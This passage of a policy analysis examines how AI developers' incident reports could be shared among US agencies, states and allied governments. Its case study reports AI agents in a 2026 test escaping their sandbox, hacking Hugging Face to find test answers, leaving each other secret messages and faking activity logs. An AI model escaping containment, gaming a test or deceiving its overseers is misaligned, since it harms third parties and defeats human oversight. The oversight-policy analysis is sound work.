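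Cal OES or CAISI could keep the main report unclassified, store it on computers with no internet connection, and record who opened it. A few cleared staff could read the intelligence agencies' addenda. Experts who could not get a clearance could then still read the main report, though they might not know why a cleared colleague had asked them to reread a particular paragraph.

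## Sharing reports among agencies and with allied governments

No recipient described so far could judge every report alone. Cal OES might need CAISI's testers, CAISI might need the NSA's intelligence, and any of them might want the UK AI Security Institute's knowledge of how models evade monitors. But even an unclassified report contains a company's secrets, so an official cannot simply forward it.

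### What lets a US agency pass a report on

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year, unless the disclosure is "authorized by law." Agencies generally treat giving a document to another agency for official work as different from publishing it. But the act does not clearly make this distinction, so a cautious official will look for a statute that permits the transfer. The official can also rely on a regulation if Congress gave the agency the power to write it, as the Supreme Court held in 1979, but not on a phone call from the White House.

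Freedom-of-information law does not stop agencies from sharing a report, but anyone can ask any agency with a copy to release it. The exemption for confidential business information should protect each copy, and a 1987 executive order generally requires an agency to warn the company before releasing anything, so that the company can object. Still, each agency with a copy must recognize what it is and apply the exemption correctly.

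The Trade Secrets Act does not cover state employees, so if CAISI gave a report to Cal OES, California law would have to protect it. Lawmakers wrote SB 53's public-records exemption for reports that developers file with the state, not for copies from a federal agency.

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives handle sharing differently. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, has a clause on sharing. Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, relies mainly on a need-to-know rule.

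| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Other federal agencies | The Secretary of Commerce may share "where appropriate," including with intelligence and law enforcement agencies | No express permission; only "personnel with a specific need to know" may have access |
| State officials | No express permission | State attorneys general may opt in to receive reports |
| Limits on the next reader | The same confidentiality rules and limits on use | Possible regulations on secure transmission to the states |
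| Shield from state public-records laws | Yes | None for the quarterly summaries |
| Allied governments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Under Moran's bill, the FBI could receive a report about stolen model weights and use it to find the thief, but prosecutors could not use it as evidence against the developer. The developer would also keep its trade-secret rights and legal privilege after filing. Without that protection, a rival could argue in court that the developer had given up its trade secret by disclosing it to the government.

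Oddly, the FRONTIER Act would let a state attorney general get every quarterly summary by opting in, but would require a CAISI researcher in the Under Secretary's own department to show a specific need to know. The Under Secretary could probably approve that researcher, since the bill does not specify whose personnel may qualify, but an official worried about the Trade Secrets Act might want clearer permission.

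Moran's clause is better for reports on automated research, which often need a second opinion. But under it, the developer might never learn who had read its report. Congress could require the Secretary to log each transfer and tell the developer about it, except when that would harm an investigation.

### A taskforce that shares experts

Agencies can also send their experts to the information instead of copying it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced one such arrangement in November 2024, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute, now CAISI, chaired it. The first members came from the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop tests and assess risks in fields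 from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

TRAINS lets a weapons scientist help CAISI test a model without the Department of Energy keeping a file on the company. Reports on internal use could be handled the same way. If a developer reported that its model had probed the company's network, CAISI could ask an NSA specialist to read two paragraphs of the report in CAISI's office and advise whether the probing looked like sabotage.

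The taskforce continued after the change of administration. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and evaluators from across the government could join CAISI's tests of developers' models through it, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

TRAINS exists for research and testing, and NIST's announcement of it does not mention any power to demand companies' reports or any rules for circulating them. The chair of TRAINS has probably lost influence to the NSA and the White House since then. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office and that outside experts want it to tell the public as much as it used to.

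### The agreement between the US and British institutes

On April 1, 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a partnership between the two countries' institutes. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, Donelan said the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models and test at least one public model together.

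The two sides also agreed to exchange staff and information, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts," as quoted by The AI Report. Because exchanges must comply with contracts, the memorandum does not override any promise of confidentiality in a developer's agreement with CAISI.

In November 2024, NIST announced the institutes' first joint test of a model before its release, which covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the results. One set of tests measured a skill close to automated AI research by asking the model to make other machine-learning models better or faster. On a scale where 100% matched the best human improvement, Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model tested. A month later, the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, which performed about as well as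 earlier models on most tasks but solved three cryptography problems that none of them had solved.

In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology agreement, in which they promised that the institutes would work more closely together. The United States reportedly suspended it that December in a trade dispute.

The institutes kept working together anyway. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. One test had 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the tasks on average. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards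 did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

The speed is encouraging, but this case was easy because anyone could use Kimi K3 and no American or British company had given either institute confidential information about it. In a joint study of how Anthropic supervises its research agents, the two teams would need Anthropic's agreement before sharing information with each other.

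Companies have mostly dealt with each institute separately for that kind of information. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has worked with both institutes on the same products, including its agents. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also describes partnerships with each government.

### The international network

The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. AISI says the new name reflects a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven methods.

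The network mainly shares methods. It has published a list of good practices and open questions for evaluating models, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work, according to AISI. Sharing methods is useful even if governments never share companies' reports with each other. If the members agreed on how to count the share of research that AI does without supervision, a figure reported in California would mean the same thing in London or Tokyo.

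The network would be a poor channel for the reports themselves. The European Commission's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, can fine developers. A company that had written frankly to a testing institute would not expect its report to reach an enforcement agency through a scientific group. Leaks would also be harder to trace if more members received each report.

### Why intelligence alliances do not solve the problem

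The United States and Britain already share material far more sensitive than a developer's report. Under a 1946 agreement, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, exchange intercepted communications and analysis largely by default. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined, forming the group known as the Five Eyes.

A country that shares a secret with its allies keeps control of it, and they need its permission to pass it on. Governments take this rule seriously. When Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo prisoner, asked English courts to publish seven paragraphs summarizing American intelligence about his treatment, the British government resisted for more than a year, warning that Washington might share less in the future. A court released the paragraphs in 2010, after an American judge had made similar findings public.

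A developer's report in CAISI's files falls outside this system because CAISI is a civilian technical center and the report is a company's account of its own work rather than intelligence that the government collected. Its contents could still reach the alliance indirectly if the NSA received a copy and used it in a classified analysis, such as one of Chinese attempts to steal model weights. The NSA might then share that analysis with GCHQ, provided it could lawfully include the company's secrets.

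The British institute still might not see the report, because many of its researchers lack the clearance to read Top Secret documents. British intelligence officers might therefore learn of a problem with a lab's monitoring without the British scientists who study monitoring finding out.

### One report's route to London

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gives CAISI its report on an unreleased model that runs half of the developer's training experiments. CAISI wants the British team that tests monitors to read the report, because the developer reports seeing "no attempt to evade monitoring" and CAISI doubts the monitoring would catch one. The NSA has added a classified page to the report about a foreign government's interest in the model.

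| Whose consent | Why CAISI or the institute would need it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its confidentiality agreement and the Trade Secrets Act protect the report | It may fear that its methods will reach a rival |
| The Commerce Department | Its lawyers must approve the release and check whether export controls cover any technical details | Nobody may want to approve the first case |
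| The NSA | It controls the classified page | It may let GCHQ see the page but not the institute |
| The White House | No law clearly requires its consent, but officials may expect to be asked | It may see the report as a national advantage |
| The UK institute | It must accept CAISI's conditions on storage, readers and further sharing | It may be unable to promise complete secrecy |
| CAISI and the developer again | The institute may want to show the report to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre or to another country | Either may refuse |

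If the NSA refuses, CAISI can still share the report by removing the classified page, since the British team can assess the monitoring without it. A White House request to hold back a report, like its September request that companies hold back new models, would be harder to get around.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act makes it difficult for the institute to promise secrecy. The Act exempts information that another government supplies in confidence, but officials must still weigh the public interest in releasing it. They would probably refuse a request for a lab's research methods, but they could not guarantee that a tribunal would uphold the refusal.

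The developer's consent matters most, because with it CAISI has little reason to worry about the Trade Secrets Act. The developer could also avoid most of the issues in the table by sending the report directly to the UK AI Security Institute. It would then need to authorize CAISI and the institute to discuss the report, because otherwise they might both read it but not discuss it with each other.

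### The case for sharing with allies

A lab's mistake can cause harm in another country, as it did when one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare portal. If a developer reports that an agent may have reached a foreign hospital's network, the agency receiving the report should be able to warn that country the same day, whatever it decides about sharing the rest of the report.

Most allies also have no leading developer of their own to ask. In April 2026, after AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Liz Kendall, then British technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada. Those governments can test released models, but they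 cannot observe automated research at a lab in San Francisco.

The United States would benefit too. An American official seeking the best available opinion on a lab's monitoring would have good reason to ask AISI, which has the larger technical staff and has tested how well monitors catch escapes.

OpenAI's June blueprint calls for "trusted channels for information sharing" among democracies and a common way to measure and communicate progress toward recursive self-improvement. Without shared measurements, the company argues, developers may feel more pressure to race. A lab that overestimates how far a rival has automated its research might cut its own safety checks to catch up. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in shared measurements, since countries that measure the same things are less likely to impose conflicting rules, but that interest does not make its argument wrong.

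### The case against

Information shared with an allied government can leak. In May 2017, British police briefly stopped giving American officials information about the Manchester Arena bombing after evidence from the scene appeared in *The New York Times*. They resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. A developer would find it harder to recover from a leak of its training method, because a rival that had learned the method would keep using it.

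Allied governments also have their own companies to favor. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and Google DeepMind is based in London. AISI has a research partnership with DeepMind that includes shared data and work on monitoring models' reasoning. The partnership is sensible, but if AISI received reports from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have to keep the people who read them off that project, or at least persuade the two companies that DeepMind wouldn't learn what the reports contained. That would be awkward, because AISI would probably want the researchers who know the most about monitoring to do both.

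Sharing could also lead developers to put less in their reports. The limits in Moran's bill on how reports can be used would not bind a British or European regulator, so a company's lawyers would write every report as though the strictest government might read it.

CAISI may have its own reason to withhold reports from allied governments. According to NIST, CAISI's mission includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. A report that a lab had fallen behind in supervising its agents could give a foreign government grounds for such regulation. An official deciding whether to share it would have to choose between the ally's safety and an American company's freedom from foreign rules.

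These objections apply most strongly to sending full reports to every member of the network, but less to showing selected information to the British institute, which cannot fine anyone and has handled unreleased American models for years.

### Summaries, consent and reading rooms

CAISI could send allies a summary that omits the technical methods. For the example report, CAISI might write that a developer's model runs about half of the experiments, that people check a fifth of the results before the next experiment begins, and that nobody has tested the monitor against staged escapes. Britain's AISI could suggest a test from that alone. But even the model's share of the experiments might interest a competitor, and if CAISI has misunderstood the original report, AISI would have nothing to check the summary against.

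CAISI could share more if it had the developer's consent. Companies whose mergers need approval in several countries often sign waivers that let the competition authorities discuss their files, because conflicting decisions would cost the companies money. An AI developer has less to gain from consenting, and would be most likely to refuse when a report was embarrassing. CAISI could reduce this problem by asking in its testing agreements for advance consent to share reports on defined subjects, such as monitoring failures.

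Reading rooms would let allies see the original report without keeping a copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could similarly require auditors to read documents on the company's premises and forbid them to make copies or take notes. British researchers could read American developers' reports under similar conditions at the companies' London offices. But this would make it harder for them to compare a report with their own test results.

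European governments let lawmakers read, but not copy, drafts of a proposed trade agreement with the United States in guarded reading rooms. Greenpeace still published 248 pages of the drafts in May 2016. Software might protect reports better than a guarded room. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways for outsiders to analyze data without receiving it. A British researcher could use such a system to learn what share of a lab's results people had checked, without seeing the experiments.

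Congress could also authorize sharing without the developer's consent, as it did for drug inspections. A 2012 law lets the Food and Drug Administration give trade secrets from factory inspections to foreign regulators that have shown they can protect them, and since 2017 the agency has shared full inspection reports with European counterparts. A similar law for AI could let CAISI send AISI the parts of a report about supervision and monitoring, but still require the developer's consent to share training methods. The law would need to limit what Britain could do with the shared parts, and because the 2024 memorandum is not binding, Britain would have to accept those limits in a binding agreement.

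## Filing the same report with several governments

From January 2027, a developer with a serious incident could have to report it to five bodies: Cal OES, New York's financial regulator, two offices in Illinois and the European Commission's AI Office. Congress may add a sixth. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of how these duties work together, because few of the many officials who wanted to know about it had a right to a report.

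OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a closed environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face stopped it, told law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took about ten days to confirm to Hugging Face that its models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told the public on July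 21.

### Was the break-in reportable?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the attack meets the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. The attack caused so little harm that it could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the deception because, in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet is that the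 deception show materially higher catastrophic risk, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Cal OES had already decided the attack was not reportable by August 10, when Jonathan Snow, who helps run its homeland security division, testified at a legislative hearing. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but most such incidents do not involve a company's own agents attacking someone else. Cal OES could reasonably have reconsidered after news of the faked logs came out.

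The EU's rules are broader. They set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the attack probably counted as one. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

The FRONTIER Act is the easier of the two House bills to apply, because the attack looks like a loss of control. OpenAI could dispute that term, but it did not know where its agents were until another company's servers had been hacked. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act requires some reports only if the developer reasonably believes that national security or public safety is at stake. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that it did not believe this, since it called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident."

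The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI discovered the incident on July 21, the latest date it could have been.

| Law or bill | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | Who would be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, according to Cal OES | Cal OES | August 5 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Probably not, if the state reads the definition as Cal OES does | New office in the financial regulator | July 24 |
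| Illinois's SB 315 | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | July 24 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but not yet enforceable | Probably | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | July 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Probably, as loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | July 24 |
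| AI Incident Reporting Act | No, a bill | Uncertain | Secretary of Commerce | July 28, or sooner if serious harm was under way |

The real deadlines could have been earlier. OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. New York's 72-hour period can start before a company has confirmed an incident, so an official there might have started counting before the attack on Hugging Face began. A California official would have counted from the day OpenAI discovered the incident, and might have accepted the same report as on time.

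Word of the attack could have reached Cal OES one other way. If OpenAI reassessed the catastrophic risk of its internal use after July, it had to send the office a summary. Nobody outside the two organizations knows whether it did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

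### What OpenAI told governments

OpenAI told the AI Office in Brussels about the attack. It also said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, but that doesn't establish whether Cal OES was one of them. By July 23 the White House was monitoring the situation (Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI would not comment (Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

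Other officials had to ask OpenAI for information. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded records, and OpenAI promised them a technical report, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Alabama's attorney general sent his own subpoena (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena. In October, the Commission disclosed that it had also asked for more information.

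This list is relevant to complaints about duplicate filings, because OpenAI had to answer at least five separate sets of questions about the same few weeks even though hardly any law required a report. Some of the officials who asked would have investigated anyway, but a copy of a good report might have satisfied others.

OpenAI published a great deal. It also let METR and Redwood investigate, but only for the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure, and suggests that Congress ask OpenAI what internal rules it has for telling governments about such events.

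California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders.

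He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have concealed incidents, or the two counts may use different definitions. No law required OpenAI to count these events in a particular way, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

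OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. Its spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants the court to order changes and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, but he would first have had to show that the company broke that law.

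### California's offer to accept a federal filing

SB 53 already contains a way to avoid filing twice. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are about as strict as California's or stricter, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The federal rules must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal rules instead. If the developer breaks those rules, it also breaks California's law, so the state can still punish it. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rules stop qualifying.

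The provision has gaps. It covers only incident reports, so a developer would still owe Cal OES the quarterly internal-use summaries, which are in a different section of the act. It applies only to federal rules, so a company that had reported to New York within 72 hours would still have to file in California. The federal rules also do not have to require that California receive a copy, so Cal OES could accept a filing with CAISI without ever seeing it and leave the incident out of its annual report to the Legislature.

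Because the provision in SB 53 covers guidance documents, Cal OES could consider designating the October 2026 guidance on control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA, if its timing is strict enough and its purpose fits. The federal government cannot enforce that guidance, but it would then bind any developer that chose to follow it in place of SB 53. Few developers would choose it, because it covers far more events than California's own definition. The provision will probably matter more if Congress passes a reporting law and leaves the state laws in place.

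### Preemption with copies for the states

The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' filings with a single filing to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to get copies. Section 9 would bar states from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind this section targets. The act would leave generally applicable laws alone, so Bonta could probably still bring his present lawsuit.

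This would remove most of the paperwork while letting the states see what companies file. It would also change which office in each state sees the reports. In California, the copy would go to the Attorney General, who can sue, and Cal OES would depend on someone calling it if a report described an emergency. The number of copies might not fall, either. If all 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI opted in, every quarterly summary would go to at least 16 government offices.

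The June draft of the same proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. A document from Trahan's office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized," with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards, but the draft did not distinguish federalizing from preemption, according to Roll Call. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a ceiling.

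A time limit would force Congress to check whether the federal recipient was working. However, a two-person office is easy to close and would take a long time to rebuild. If developers stopped reporting to Cal OES for three years, California would probably have nobody left who could compare a new summary with an old one.

### What happened with cyberattacks

Congress has faced the same problem with hacked companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in fields such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours. Because many already had to report to other regulators, the act exempts a company that must give another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time. The exemption applies only if CISA and that agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. A federal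 agency that receives a report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

The design fits AI reports well because the company writes one report and the agencies send copies to each other. A filing with one agency cannot replace a filing with another until the first agency has arranged to share what it receives, a step missing from SB 53.

Progress has been slow, though. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them, so three and a half years after the act passed, companies still had no duty to report under it. Many agreements might be needed, since in 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Far fewer bodies receive reports on AI so far, and officials could sign agreements now, before each body has built its own forms and computer system. The act also deals only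 with federal agencies, whereas an arrangement for AI would have to include the states, and Congress cannot simply order a state office to sign.

Until 1996, banks reported suspicious transactions by sending separate forms to several agencies. Since then, they have sent the reports to one Treasury bureau, where regulators and investigators can look them up. This system has lasted for 30 years, but a single filing that many people can read carries much of the same risk of leaks as separate filings. A Treasury official gave a journalist a large number of the reports, and in 2020 news organizations around the world published stories based on more than 2,100 of them.

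### A common form

Officials could agree on a common form without waiting for Congress. California requires very little in an incident report, and nothing stops Cal OES from accepting a longer one. A developer could therefore send the same report to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, marking the legal definition it is reporting under in each place.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that would make the longer version useful: how hard it was to get out of the closed environment, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether the company's own monitoring detected the problem and how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before. After July, officials in several places asked OpenAI for similar information. Arnold and Llerena would also let a company send a bare notice while it is still dealing with an incident and provide the details afterward. That would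 help with mismatched deadlines, because the company could send the notice to every government within 72 hours and the full account on one agreed date.

A form does not determine which events must be reported. If California still thinks that an attack by 700 agents falls below its threshold, it will receive nothing about the attack, while Brussels receives ten pages. Arnold and Llerena want the states to lower that threshold and share the information they already hold. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing internal-use assessments, since those are the documents most likely to matter to national security. The AI Office could also share, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The United States would need to decide which of its offices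 counts as an AI regulator, and CAISI, for example, does not regulate anyone.

### One recipient or several

Filing four short forms takes staff time, but the expense is minor next to that of a training run. In 2025, when OpenAI was lobbying against state rules, it wrote to Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot," as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But a company that trains models above the states' threshold is not a small business in the ordinary sense. Staff time matters most in the first three days of an incident, when the engineers who understand it are also trying to stop it.

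The risk of leaks is a stronger objection, at least for the summaries. A rival would gain little from learning the date of an incident, but could gain more from a description of how a lab automates its research. Each extra copy could be exposed through another office's computers, staff or public-records law.

Filing several reports also produces differing accounts of the same incident. Accounts of the July attack differed even without multiple filings. OpenAI's first statement named one model and mentioned another, Bloomberg counted three, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" a model that was still being tested internally. An honest company that reports to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days will know more by the second report, so the two will differ.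 Its lawyers know that an opponent could compare them in court, and the safest way to avoid a contradiction is to write very little in both.

A single recipient could also link reports from different companies. In the days before July 21, Hugging Face knew about an attack but had not identified the attacker, and OpenAI had agents that had been behaving strangely for weeks. A body that received reports from both might have made the connection sooner.

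But a single recipient can also be wrong, with no other office to correct it. Cal OES concluded that the attack was outside its responsibilities, while Bonta investigated and the Commission asked OpenAI for more than the company had volunteered. If Cal OES had been the only body entitled to be told, the government's record of the attack might have ended on August 10. Disagreement between offices is untidy, but it shows legislators where a definition has failed.

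A developer that reports to only one government body could be left with no recipient, because such arrangements do not always last. President Trump revoked the order behind the first federal reporting rule before any company had filed under it. CAISI has had several directors since 2025, and the British institute lost access to new American models for weeks. SB 53 would have survived each of these changes had it been in force, because a president cannot revoke a state law.

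Filing with more governments protects against this only if someone reads the reports. Three offices with two analysts each are no substitute for one that understands how a lab trains its models, and each may assume that another is asking the hard questions.

A second recipient provides most of the protection, provided that it answers to different politicians from the first. Capture of both a federal office and a state office is much less likely than capture of just one, while third and fourth copies mainly add risk. Wider distribution is justified for incident reports, which contain fewer secrets and may need a fast response in several places. For the summaries, two full copies and a log of everyone who opens them would be better than the 16 copies that the FRONTIER Act might produce. The developer should have to send both copies itself, on the same day and in the same words, so that neither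 government can keep the other from seeing the report.
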